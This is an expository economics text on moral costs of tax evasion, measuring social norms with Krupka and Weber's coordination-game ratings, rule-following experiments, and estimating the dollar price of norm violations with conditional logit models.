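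Guilt outside the utility function, like any cost in fixed units of utility, is equivalent to a larger sum of money for a richer person. A decorator with ten times the income but the same $20 cash job gains 0.102 units from evasion instead of 0.315, so guilt of 0.2 units deters her but not the poorer decorator. Guilt of $5.50 inside the function deters both. The comparison changes again if the richer decorator also hides ten times as much. Weibull and Villa show that with logarithmic utility, and with taxes and penalties proportional to income, evading gives the same gain in utility at every income. A given cost outside the function then deters rich and poor equally, while $5.50 inside it is trivial compared with the $60 the richer decorator could save.

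The placement also affects how much people hide. A fixed cost outside the function, as in the expense-claim example, decides only whether the decorator cheats and not by how much. The same fixed cost inside the function makes her feel poorer, and with square-root utility poorer people take smaller risks, so she may hide slightly less. (Either way, $76 kept by cheating has become a different outcome from an honest $76, which matters when economists ask whether such choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility.)

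### An estimate from a tax experiment

Eisenhauer places the cost inside the function and charges it per dollar, so that each hidden dollar loses λ whether or not auditors find it. The taxpayer then hides approximately

Y − D = (t − pf − λ) / (A p(1 − p)f²)

The numerator is the average gain from hiding a dollar minus the moral cost of hiding it. In the denominator, p(1 − p)f² is the variance of the penalty on that dollar, and A is the decorator's absolute risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as she gets richer. A proportional moral cost can produce partial evasion here, rather than the all-or-nothing result of the expense-claim example, because each further hidden dollar adds more risk than the one before. She declares everything if λ is at least t − pf, which is 27 cents in her case.

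Eisenhauer estimated λ using data from an experiment by James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee. In each of 25 rounds, 105 students received an income of 2 to 3 tokens, which they could later exchange for cash, and decided how much to declare. They knew the tax rate (10% to 50%), the chance of an audit (2% to 6%) and the penalty (20% to 100% of undeclared income). On average they declared a third of their income, and only two students declared all of it in every round.

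Eisenhauer estimates λ at about 15 cents per undeclared dollar, with a range of 13 to 17. At the average settings, a hidden token gained 0.276 tokens, so the moral cost offset more than half of the gain. With the estimated risk aversion and no moral cost, the formula predicts that the average participant would hide 3.4 tokens, more than the 2.5 she received. With the moral cost, it predicts 1.5, and participants actually hid 1.7. Without a moral cost, relative risk aversion would have to be 22 instead of 11 to explain the same behaviour.

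The comparison between 22 and 11 is weaker than it looks because both figures measure risk against the income of a single round. Measured against everything a student owned, even 11 would become implausibly large, so part of what the model counts as risk aversion is probably something else. Each participant faced only one set of rules, so Eisenhauer had to infer the moral cost from differences between sessions. The estimate of λ would therefore also include anything else that made people declare income regardless of the odds, such as overestimating the chance of an audit. Eisenhauer acknowledges that participants may also have treated the exercise as a game of chance and set their moral views aside, and presents the result mainly as an illustration of the method.

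### Tax evasion and benefit fraud

A moral cost can also explain why people judge two crimes differently when the money and the risks are the same. Suppose a benefit claimant has a $20 cash job and would lose $6 of benefits by declaring it. She faces the same 5% chance of an audit and the same $6 fine as the decorator. Their gambles are identical, so a model without moral costs predicts that they will make the same choice. But a person whose guilt is equivalent to losing $5 for cheating the tax office and $7 for cheating the benefit office would commit the first fraud and refuse the second.

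In their 2024 article, Barile, Cullis and Jones cite evidence that people condemn benefit fraud more severely than tax evasion, even though estimates put the financial loss from tax evasion higher. They start from Levitt and List's utility function and let the moral term depend on a person's politics, religion and general strictness, as well as on norms and scrutiny. They call these influences together her "moral hinterland". They expect people on the right to be more lenient towards tax evasion than towards benefit fraud, and people on the left to be the reverse. In their model, each person chooses the degree of honesty that minimises the sum of the tax she pays and the moral cost she bears. Because moral costs differ between people, some can evade while others never do, which the amoral model cannot explain when everyone faces the same odds.

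Barile, Cullis and Jones (2025), in *Ain't that a shame*, applied these ideas to 2,942 responses from a 2016 national British survey. They examined whether people regard the two frauds as morally equivalent and whether a person's moral hinterland is associated with their intentions to commit them.

Other surveys differ on which fraud people think is worse. *Is benefit fraud more or less wrong than tax evasion?* reports that Italian and English students judged benefit fraud more harshly than tax evasion of equal value. *How & why do we treat tax evasion & welfare fraud differently?*, on the website Power to Persuade, describes a survey of 3,000 Australians and New Zealanders in which the researchers expected the same result but found the opposite. Both findings count against a model in which only money and risk matter. A model with a moral cost could fit either finding, so economists who want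 to predict which fraud is more common in a country would have to measure attitudes there and show that people who condemn a fraud are less likely to commit it.

### Conscience or reports from employers

The argument that low evasion reveals moral costs assumes that the chance of discovery equals the audit rate, which is often wrong for wages. Where employers report what they pay, the tax office can compare their figures with the employee's return without an audit. If the decorator's $20 came from such an employer, her chance of discovery might be 95%. Her expected gain of $5.40 from evading would then become an expected loss of $5.40, and she would declare the money even if evasion had no moral cost for her.

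Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested this explanation in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The audits found almost no evasion of income that third parties such as employers had reported, but substantial evasion of income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. Earlier audits and threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but didn't affect third-party-reported income. Higher tax rates also increased evasion of self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with their effect on legal tax avoidance.

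Kleven and colleagues conclude that a rational model without moral costs can explain all of this, once it separates the two kinds of income. Their results remove the main support for large moral costs, since the same people who look honest about their wages often hide other income. Smaller moral costs remain possible. A decorator who would give up $5 to avoid the guilt of evading still evades when she thinks the chance of an audit is 5%. If a letter convinces her that it is 10%, her expected gain drops to $4.80, which is less than $5, and she declares the money. A response to threats therefore doesn't show that moral costs are absent. Many people also declare some income that they could hide, whether from guilt, dislike of risk or fear that a large omission would attract attention.

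In Uruguay both employees and employers report wages, but the authorities make limited use of the employers' reports, so employees can still under-report without being caught. Bergolo, Leites and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Tax Evader?*, compared the returns of 151,565 wage earners with what their employers had reported. They found that 15.5% had declared too little and 3.9% too much. If these were all innocent mistakes, the two shares should be similar. Most people declared their wages in full, which could reflect moral costs or a belief that the tax office checks.

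Bergolo and colleagues then surveyed 6,078 of these taxpayers, using honesty games played for money and questions about their values. The answers barely separated evaders from the rest, whereas a clear separation would be expected if differences in moral cost decided who evades. Among those who said that evasion is never justifiable, 13.4% had under-reported their wages, compared with 14.0% of those who thought it sometimes or always justifiable. Given a random evader and a random honest taxpayer, a model using all 24 measures of social preferences identified the evader 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 61.7% for economic factors such as the tax rate, and 89.9% for the behaviour of current and former coworkers.

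Weibull and Villa's model would predict the coworker result if guilt and shame depend on the people around the taxpayer. But coworkers can also tell each other what the tax office fails to check. And since Bergolo and colleagues take employers' reports as correct, an employer who overstated everyone's pay would make a whole office look dishonest. The results for the games and questions may be weak partly because people who are honest in one setting aren't always honest in another, and wages are only one of the things a taxpayer can misreport. A tax that the authorities don't enforce, such as the church tax in one German field experiment, gives a cleaner test, because a person without a conscience has no reason to pay it.

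## Measuring the norm and how much people care about it

Inferring a norm from people's behaviour and then using it to explain that same behaviour is circular. Krupka and Weber observed in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) that economists usually introduced norms this way. They instead measure the norm first, by asking one group of people how appropriate each action is, and then use the answers to predict what a second group will do.

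In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber observed that economists usually brought in norms after the fact. They instead measure the norm first, by asking one group how appropriate each action is, and then use the answers to predict what a second group will do.

### Paying people to match each other's ratings

For Krupka and Weber, a norm is something people expect one another to know, and it covers every available action, not only the best one. Arriving five minutes late to meet friends at a bar, for example, is a smaller breach than arriving five minutes late to a funeral.

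Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people at universities in Pittsburgh and Michigan. Each participant read about a dictator game that she would never play and saw the dictator's possible actions and the payoffs from each. She rated every action as "very socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially inappropriate", "somewhat socially appropriate" or "very socially appropriate". Each participant rated several games, and the experimenters then drew one game and one action at random. They paid her an extra $5 or $10, depending on the location, if her rating of that action was the most common one in her session. They left out a neutral option because participants might have settled on it whatever the norm was.

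The bonus is meant to separate the norm from personal opinion. Suppose a participant sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 but expects most of the others to rate it very inappropriate. If the draw picks that action, she can expect to win the bonus only by giving their rating instead of her own. Everyone faces the same incentive, so the task is a coordination game, in which people do best by matching each other's choices. Any rating would win if enough people picked it. The method therefore works only if participants guess others' answers from the shared norm and not from some other feature that stands out.

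Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 and took the average. For the equal split in the ordinary dictator game, 83% of participants answered "very appropriate", 14% "somewhat appropriate" and 3% "somewhat inappropriate", so the appropriateness rating is

N = 0.83 × 1 + 0.14 × ⅓ − 0.03 × ⅓ = 0.87

### The same division by giving and by taking

One group of 107 participants rated the standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. The other 92 rated a "bully" version, in which both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions.

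| Final division (dictator–recipient) | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10–$0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9–$1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8–$2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7–$3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6–$4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5–$5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take $0 | 0.93 |
| $4–$6 | Give $6 | 0.57 | Give $1 | 0.48 |
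| $3–$7 | Give $7 | 0.42 | Give $2 | 0.31 |
| $2–$8 | Give $8 | 0.32 | Give $3 | 0.20 |
| $1–$9 | Give $9 | 0.22 | Give $4 | 0.10 |
| $0–$10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

In both games, participants rated the equal split highest and keeping everything lowest. But they judged every division that favours the dictator more harshly when she had to take money to reach it. This difference was clear for the divisions from $9–$1 to $6–$4 and only marginally significant for $10–$0. For the equal split and the divisions that favour the recipient, the differences between the games could be due to chance.

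These ratings lead to testable predictions. In Krupka and Weber's formula, with utility measured in dollars, a dictator whose norm sensitivity γ is 2.8 gets 10 − 2.8 × 0.80 = 7.76 from keeping everything in the standard game and 5 + 2.8 × 0.87 = 7.44 from splitting equally, so she keeps everything. In the bully game, her payoffs and γ are the same but the ratings differ. The same two divisions now give her 7.48 and 7.60, so she takes none of the recipient's $5.

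The ratings also predict how dictators who don't split equally will choose. Taking instead of giving lowers the rating of an $8–$2 split by 0.23 but that of a $10–$0 split by only 0.10. The $8–$2 split therefore loses more of its appeal than keeping everything does, and a larger share of these dictators should keep everything in the bully game. When Krupka and Weber had other students play the two games for money, the students' choices matched both predictions.

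Participants also rated other variants, including John List's game, where adding the option of taking $1 made people give less. They rated giving nothing at −0.75 when the dictator could only give, but at −0.26 when she could also take. In another variant, the dictator could leave with the $10 without the recipient ever learning that there had been anything to share. Participants rated this at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping the $10 in the standard game. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, had 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rate splits of £10. These participants judged offers less appropriate when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when the person made them herself, although the most common answer did not change.

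### Tests of the rating task

Krupka and Weber argue that participants are not just reporting what they would do themselves or what they expect dictators to do. If they were, almost everyone would have to believe that they or others would split the money equally, which is far from how dictators behave. Krupka and Weber also cite an experiment in which foreign-born students in the United States rated tipping and punctuality differently when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country. That suggests the students were reporting a group's norm and not their own habits.

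People with a stake in the game might skew their ratings to excuse what they did. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tested this with 114 students in Maastricht. Seventy-six played a €10 dictator game before rating it, and 38 spectators only rated it. Dictators rated keeping everything at −0.86, recipients at −0.84 and spectators at −0.81. With 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small bias, but probably not a large one. Personal opinions seem more vulnerable to this bias. Erkut and colleagues cite a study in which people who had broken their own standards of fairness in a game later adjusted their judgements to fit what they had done.

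In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) gave participants something other than the norm to coordinate on by putting a face beside each rating, from a frown to a smile. The smile beside "very socially appropriate" was slightly larger than the other faces. In a pilot game where people only had to pick the same face as everyone else, 88% chose the large smile. But when 773 people rated the dictator game, with or without faces, the faces did not noticeably change the ratings of gifts between nothing and half.

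The faces did change the ratings of very generous gifts. Without faces, 37% of people called giving away all $10 very appropriate, compared with 52% with the large smile. There is no clear norm about such gifts. In Krupka and Weber's own data, 43% called giving everything away very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate, a disagreement that can't be seen in the average of 0.18. An average rating near zero can therefore mean either that people see an action as a minor matter or that they disagree about it. When they disagree, irrelevant details of the task can change the result. In the published version, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021) extended the tests to more than 3,000 participants and again found the method robust, especially where the norm is clear.

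The most direct replication, *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025), compared five ways of collecting the ratings among 751 Americans online. With the original method, only 3 of the 22 ratings differed significantly from those of 2013. Participants rated taking 0.22 lower than giving on average across the five divisions that favour the dictator, compared with 0.19 lower in the original ratings.

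Two other results from Huffman and colleagues raise doubts about the role of the bonus. Removing it made no reliable difference to the ratings, and almost half of the people using the original method at first misunderstood how they should answer. The instructions probably contribute to this, since they ask for participants' own opinions even though the bonus rewards matching other people's answers. Huffman and colleagues let participants continue only once they had answered correctly. The resulting ratings were similar to those from 2013, which suggests that any confusion in 2013 did little damage.

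They also asked 151 people what they believed was socially appropriate, with no bonus for matching other people's answers. The gap between giving and taking was 0.43, about twice as large as with the original method, and these answers predicted the choices in the original experiment slightly better. Guessing at other people's guesses may make participants uncertain and pull their answers closer together, in which case the original method understates how differently people judge the two games. Alternatively, the simpler question may pick up personal opinions as well as the norm. Huffman and colleagues advise against relying on it where norms are contested, because people may give the answer that makes them look good. They also cite a comparison, using other dictator games, in which Krupka and Weber's method predicted behaviour best.

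### Measuring one person's norm sensitivity

The ratings do not measure a particular person's norm sensitivity, γ. An economist could estimate γ from how much that person gives in a dictator game, but the person might give because she cares about the recipient. To separate these motives, the economist needs a rule that is costly to follow and helps nobody.

Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov introduced a measure of how much people care about following norms in 2016. Participants moved a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. The rule was to wait for green, which cost them money, and 62.5% followed it. They reasoned that someone who pays to follow a pointless rule is also likely to pay to follow norms about sharing or honesty.

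The red-light task of Gächter and colleagues is a simpler version with one light. They tested 14,034 people across four sets of experiments, and 55% to 70% followed the rule in the basic versions. By doing so, participants gave up 48% of what they could have earned. Gächter and colleagues put the comparable figure at 28% in dictator games and 75% in games where people can lie for money. The stakes were small, though, since each participant started with a sum worth $1.

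Because everyone faces the same price, waiting reveals only a lower limit on a person's norm sensitivity, γ. Suppose waiting costs 50 cents and the ratings of waiting and crossing differ by 1.5. A person waits if 1.5γ is greater than $0.50, which means a γ above about 0.33. She needs a γ of about 3 to split $10 equally in the standard dictator game instead of keeping it all. A person with a γ of 1 would therefore wait at the light but keep the whole $10. The task can help predict who is more likely to obey a costlier norm, but it cannot show how much they would pay to obey it.

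Waiting also takes patience, and patient people were somewhat more likely to follow the rule. In another task, which avoids this problem, participants put balls into one of two buckets, and the rule is to use the blue one although the yellow one pays more. Across five countries, 56% of choices followed the rule. In a study that repeated the task with the same people a month later, compliance was 60.8% the first time and 62.2% the second, and individuals' tendencies were stable. The measure therefore seems to capture a lasting difference between people that extends to other settings. For instance, those who waited at the red light were more likely to cooperate in a group game when others did.

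### Respect for the rule and other people's expectations

Gächter and colleagues argue that the basic red-light task leaves two reasons to wait, since it involves no penalties or harm to others. One is unconditional respect for the rule, and the other is a wish to do what other people do or approve of. The second can apply even when a person is alone, because she can still imagine what others would think.

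They first checked that people have such expectations. When 99 people completed Krupka and Weber's rating task for the red light, nearly 80% rated waiting very appropriate and 90% rated crossing at least somewhat inappropriate. Another 95 people guessed what share of participants had waited. Their median guess was 60%, close to the actual rate.

Gächter and colleagues then varied the expectations while keeping the rule the same. They asked 159 new participants whether they would wait in each of five scenarios where the share of other people who waited ranged from 0–20% to 81–100%. Another 158 participants faced the same choice in five scenarios that differed in how many others disapproved of crossing. Someone who respects the rule unconditionally waits in all five.

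| Choices across the five scenarios | When others' behaviour varied | When others' disapproval varied |
|---|---|---|
| Always waited | 20% | 19% |
| Never waited | 34% | 29% |
| Waited once enough others did or disapproved | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

About 23% of participants always waited, counting a later repetition of the experiment. In the versions that tested people's understanding of the payoffs, about 57% waited in the actual task. If the two groups are comparable, unconditional respect could account for roughly two-fifths of the compliance. People who always wait behave as if crossing had a fixed moral cost greater than the payoff they lose by waiting. Those who wait only once enough others do behave more like the people in López-Pérez's model, whose cost of breaking a norm grows with the number who keep it.

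A participant who tossed a coin for each scenario would choose to wait in all five only once in 32 times. But someone who gave the same answer five times without reading the scenarios could be counted as an unconditional rule-follower, so the 23% may include some careless participants.

Hypothetical scenarios may also miss the influence of seeing others break a rule. In another experiment, participants did the task once alone, then again either alone or while watching up to six other circles, which replayed the moves of real earlier participants. Of those who did the second round alone, 77% waited. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six broke the rule, 55% still waited. Seeing everyone wait had no reliable effect. In the die-roll experiment of Benistant and colleagues, dishonest examples likewise had more influence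 than honest ones.

In a further experiment with 490 people, watching others cross also led participants to rate crossing as less inappropriate, but did not change their rating of waiting. This complicates Krupka and Weber's remedy for circularity, because common behaviour may have shaped the norm even if an economist measures it separately from the behaviour he wants to explain. Ratings collected before a rule starts to break down may also overstate the cost of breaking it later.

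The last experiments added ordinary reasons to obey. In the basic task, 55% of participants waited. When crossing also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited, although the donation was worth more than any participant could save by crossing. Adding a 10% chance that participants who crossed would lose all their money left compliance almost unchanged at 62%, and raising that chance to 90% increased it to 78%.

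### Inattention and obedience to the experimenter

Inattention may explain some of the waiting, since compliance was lower when participants first had to answer questions about the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues reply that most people still waited, including 60% of participants in an abstract version with a grey waiting area and a cross instead of a traffic light. That version also makes it less likely that people waited out of a habit of stopping at red lights.

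The fall from 70% to 58% may overstate the effect of inattention. Gächter and colleagues point out that the questions can correct a misunderstanding, but can also prompt people to think harder about the money. Some of those who crossed may have understood the cost all along and given it more weight once the questions drew attention to it. Repeating the task provides another check on the role of inattention. Among 239 people who answered the questions and then did the task alone three times, 50% waited in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. If inattention explained most of the waiting, compliance should have fallen after the first round, because anyone who had missed the cost could see her money decreasing during that round.

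Obedience to the experimenter is harder to rule out, because the experimenter states the rule. Participants may wait to please him or because they think the study requires it. Online workers might also worry that he will refuse to approve their work if they cross instead of waiting. But 60% of 103 students in a Nottingham laboratory also waited, about the same share as online, and they did not need their work approved. The experimenter did know who the students were, however.

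Gächter and colleagues reply mainly that they set out to study obedience, that all rules require something of people, and that many come from an authority. This is a good answer if the aim is to explain why people follow laws or workplace rules. It is less convincing if an economist wants to use the task to measure sensitivity to norms such as equal sharing, which an authority does not usually announce. The five scenarios vary what other participants do or think but not what the experimenter wants, so a person who waits in all five may respect rules in general or may be deferring to the person who set this one. To tell these apart, researchers would need to vary who sets the rule or let one emerge among the participants, which Gächter and colleagues leave to future work.

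## Estimating the price of a violation from choices

Appropriateness ratings measure how wrong people consider an action, but not how much money they would give up to avoid doing it. Economists estimate that price by combining the ratings with choices people make for real money. They usually use a conditional logit, a statistical model that estimates how much weight people give each feature of their options, based on the options they choose.

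### How choices reveal the weights

The model takes the ratings formula from earlier, makes the value of money proportional to the amount, and adds noise:

U(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a) + ε

Here β is the weight on a dollar, γ is the weight on one point of the rating, and ε is a random number that differs between people and between actions. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes ε as utility that the researcher does not know and treats as random. It might reflect a mood, a slip or a motive that the researcher left out. Without ε, everyone with the same weights would make the same choice.

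Each person picks the action with the highest U, but because of the noise the economist can predict only probabilities. Let v(a) be βπ(a) + γN(a), the utility without the noise. If the noise follows what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(v(a)) / [exp(v(a₁)) + … + exp(v(aₙ))]

where a₁ to aₙ are all the available actions. With only two actions, a and b, the logarithm of the odds is simply the difference in utility:

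ln[P(a)/P(b)] = v(a) − v(b)

Suppose dictators can only keep $10 or split it equally, so keeping it brings an extra $5. In one version of the game, the rating for keeping is 1 point below the rating for splitting, and 60 of 100 dictators keep the money. In another version it is 1.5 points below, and only 40 of 100 keep it. This gives two equations:

5β − γ = ln(60/40) = 0.405

5β − 1.5γ = ln(40/60) = −0.405

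The solution is β = 0.405 and γ = 1.62, so one rating point is worth γ/β = $4. The same answer follows without the algebra. At a gap of 1.25 points, halfway between the two versions, half the dictators would choose each option, so $5 must offset 1.25 points, or $4 per point.

With eleven actions, a computer searches for the pair of weights that makes the observed choices most probable. The data contain one row for each action a person could have taken, with its payoff, its rating and whether she chose it.

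Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that economists can estimate from choices only the product of each weight and a scale factor, which depends on the size of the noise. If the noise doubled, both estimates would halve, but their ratio, which is the price of the violation, would stay the same. Economists can therefore compare prices between experiments more safely than they can compare weights.

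### The students in the standard and bully games

Krupka and Weber recruited their dictators at the end of large science and mathematics lectures at Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody could link a choice to a student. In the standard game, each dictator received an envelope containing ten $1 bills, went alone into the hallway, put any gift into a second envelope and dropped it into a sealed box. In the bully game, each of the two envelopes started with $5, and the dictator could move money either way.

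The standard game had 52 dictators and the bully game had 54. The table compares their choices with the probabilities the logit formula gives using the weights Krupka and Weber estimated from these same choices.

| Recipient ends with | Standard game: actual | Standard game: model | Bully game: actual | Bully game: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
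| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Recipients ended with $2.46 on average in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Equal splits were about twice as common in the bully game, as the ratings predicted. The evidence is weaker for the other prediction, about dictators who left the recipient less than half. Of these, 16 of 40 left nothing in the standard game and 16 of 31 in the bully game. This difference is significant in Krupka and Weber's test, which adjusts for class size, but on the raw counts alone it could easily be chance.

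The estimated weights are β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858, so one rating point is worth $2.83. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and the price of moving from the most appropriate action to the least appropriate is therefore

2γ/β = 2 × 1.858 / 0.656 = $5.66

with a standard error of 49 cents.

These weights give the following utilities, before noise, for the two most popular choices:

| | Standard game | Bully game |
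|---|---|---|
| Keep or take everything | 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07 | 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.90 = 4.89 |
| Equal split | 3.28 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90 | 3.28 + 1.858 × 0.93 = 5.01 |

Having everything instead of splitting equally carries a moral cost of $4.73 in the standard game and $5.18 in the bully game. The gain is $5 in both, so having everything ranks above an equal split in the standard game and below it in the bully game. The ranking also flipped in the earlier example with a norm sensitivity of 2.8.

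Because of the noise, the flip shifts the odds without changing everyone's choice. For every 100 dictators who split equally, the model predicts 119 who keep everything in the standard game and 89 who take everything in the bully game. In the experiment, 16 kept everything and 8 split equally in the standard game, while 16 took everything and 18 split equally in the bully game. The model gets the direction right but understates how much the students responded to the change from giving to taking.

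The formula also has no term for the recipient's payoff. Altruism cannot explain the difference between the two games, because their payoffs were identical, but it could explain some of the giving within each game. The model would count that giving as an effect of the norm, because larger gifts, up to half, also have higher ratings. The $5.66 may therefore overstate the price of breaking the norm.

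### Opting out of the game

Krupka and Weber then applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, some dictators could leave with the full $10 without the recipient learning that there had been a game. A purely selfish dictator gains nothing from this option, and an altruist who would otherwise share has no reason to use it. Yet a majority of dictators took it, and average giving fell by about half.

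A possible explanation is that opting out was rated −0.07, while keeping the $10 was rated −0.80. At $2.83 a point, the moral cost of opting out instead of splitting is $2.66, well below the $5 gain. If the other actions have their standard ratings, the weights from the Carnegie Mellon students imply that about 47% of dictators would opt out.

Krupka and Weber re-estimated the weights from the choices of these 183 dictators and got 0.811 for money and 2.304 for the rating. Both are higher than before, but their ratio is almost the same, and the price of going from the most to the least appropriate action is $5.68.

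### Taking a dollar

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) compared 24 dictators who could only give money to the recipient with 46 who could also take $1. The share who gave anything was 71% in the first group and 35% in the second, and the average transfer was $1.33 and $0.33 respectively.

In a conditional logit with fixed ratings, adding an option never changes the odds between the existing ones. The model can therefore explain why splitting the $5 became less common relative to giving nothing only if the ratings changed. The rating for giving nothing did rise, from −0.75 to −0.26. For these dictators, Krupka and Weber estimate weights of 1.456 for money and 1.941 for the rating, which makes one rating point worth $1.33. If the equal split rates about 0.87, as in the $10 game, the moral cost of giving nothing instead of splitting drops from $2.16 to $1.51. The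 gain from giving nothing is $2.50 in both versions.

To look at moral costs more directly, List let another 50 dictators take up to $5. Nearly twice as many took the full $5 as had taken $1 in the earlier version. If each person has a fixed moral cost of taking, the share who take a given amount is the share whose cost is below that amount. More people would then have a cost below $5 than below $1. But the two shares may not describe the same distribution of costs, because the option to take $5 may itself change how people judge smaller takings, just as the option to take $1 changed how they judged giving nothing.

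In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for 30 minutes. Dictators could again take up to $5, but only 13 of 47 took anything, and 66% neither gave nor took. List interprets this as a rise in the moral cost of taking. The logit could represent this rise as a lower rating for taking earned money, but Krupka and Weber's reanalysis covers only the first two versions.

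### Is there one stable price?

The price of going from the most to the least appropriate action in List's experiment is $2.67, less than half the other two estimates.

| Experiment | Dictators | Amount to divide | Price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and bully games | 106 | $10 | $5.66 ($0.49) |
| Option to leave the game | 183 | $10 | $5.68 ($0.39) |
| Option to take $1 | 70 | $5 | $2.67 ($0.98) |
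| All three together | 359 | $5 or $10 | $4.95 ($0.29) |

Krupka and Weber conclude that people have a generally stable willingness to pay roughly $5 to act appropriately. They base this partly on a test that lets the weights differ between experiments, in which no individual weight differs by a statistically significant amount. But that test examines each weight separately, and the weights for List's 70 dictators are imprecise. The prices themselves differ by about $3, more than two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

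The model also fits the choices better when the weights are allowed to differ. Its log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed choices more probable, rises from −672.3 to −649.8. If the weights were equal, chance would produce an improvement this large far less than once in a thousand times, leaving aside the sampling error in the ratings.

The size of the stakes is an obvious explanation. The three prices are 57%, 57% and 53% of the amount to divide, so the price may be a stable share of the stakes rather than a fixed number of dollars. This would fit Juan-Bartroli's proposal to rescale money along with the ratings. If the $5.66 price applied to the $5 game, giving nothing instead of splitting equally would gain $2.50 at a moral cost of about $4.60, and equal splits would be much more common than they were. Krupka and Weber acknowledge that weights from the $10 games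 predict too much fairness in the $5 game, and that much higher stakes would probably need different weights.

Two stake sizes are too few to establish a proportional rule, especially as the experiments also differed in their participants and procedures. The $10 and $100 games that Levitt and List review suggest that the rule would fail over a wider range of stakes, since dictators gave a smaller share of the larger sum. The three experiments support the more limited claim that weights from one dictator game can predict how behaviour will shift in another, including one in which dictators could avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient, but that the dollar price does not carry over to different stakes.

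### Adding personal norms

So far γ has measured the weight on a shared norm. Bašić and Verrina estimate it together with δ, the weight on a personal norm:

U(a) = βπ(a) + γS(a) + δP(a) + ε

S is the person's belief about how appropriate society considers the action, and P is how appropriate she considers it herself. Both range from −1 to 1. Each person has her own pair of ratings, whereas Krupka and Weber use a group average.

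Bašić and Verrina collected both sets of ratings online from 250 people, who came to a laboratory in Cologne about four weeks later and played four games for money. One was a €10 dictator game, and another was a €12 version with a 40% tax on gifts. In the ultimatum game, a responder could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. In the last game, a third party could pay to reduce a dictator's earnings. The two ratings were correlated but differed in about half of all cases, so the model can separate their effects.

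Of the participants, 127 chose in private. The other 123 knew that they would have to stand up afterwards, give their first name and read out their decisions. Multiplying each norm's weight by two and dividing by the weight on money gives these prices in euros:

| Game | Social norm, in private | Personal norm, in private | Social norm, in public | Personal norm, in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
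| Dictator | 2.02 | 3.85 | 5.34 | 4.05 |
| Dictator with tax | 3.72 | 4.53 | 13.33 | 9.47 |
| Ultimatum | 2.18 | 3.19 | 2.90 | 2.06 |
| Third-party punishment | 1.27 | 1.44 | 0.76 | 3.18 |

In private, violating the personal norm has a higher price than violating the social norm in every game. In the dictator game, moving from the top to the bottom of both scales would cost someone €5.87, close to Krupka and Weber's $5.66. Their single norm term may therefore also have captured some of the effect of personal norms.

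Even in private, the price of violating a personal norm ranges from €1.44 to €4.53 across the four games. The same people played all four, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain this range. The amounts at stake may explain it, since a third party could spend at most €2 on punishment, while a dictator could give away €10 or €12.

Bašić and Verrina find that an audience increased the weight on social norms in both dictator games and in the four games together, but left the weight on personal norms about the same. Even so, the price of the personal norm doubled in the dictator game with tax, because the weight on money fell from 0.338 in private to 0.146 in public while the weight on the norm hardly changed (0.765 and 0.691). Whether an audience changes the importance of personal norms therefore depends on whether one compares them with money or with the noise in people's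 choices.

The €13.33 price for the social norm in public is more than the €12 that dictators had to divide, so it is an extrapolation beyond any choice they could make. It is high mainly because the weight on money is small. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that the standard error of such a ratio is strictly undefined, because the true weight on money might be arbitrarily close to zero. This matters less when the estimated weight is many standard errors from zero, but a small weight still makes the price very sensitive to error.

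A model with both personal and social norms predicted choices statistically significantly better than a model with either one alone in 18 of 20 comparisons. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra terms heavily, the model with both norms was best in only 5 of 10 comparisons, and the model with only personal norms was best in 4. When people chose in private, personal norms alone always predicted their choices better than social norms alone.

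A personal rating might predict behaviour simply because people call whatever they want to do appropriate. Bašić and Verrina reply that participants chose the action they had rated most appropriate only 52% of the time, and that money and the social norm also improved the predictions. They then repeated the study with 208 people, paying about half of them through a procedure that hid their identities from the experimenter. Personal norms predicted choices in both groups, with a similar overall weight, so they ruled out a wish to impress the experimenter as the main explanation. Altruism remains a possible explanation, because someone who cares about the recipient may both approve of giving and give. Her personal rating would then predict her gift even if she felt no guilt about keeping the money.

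### What can distort the price

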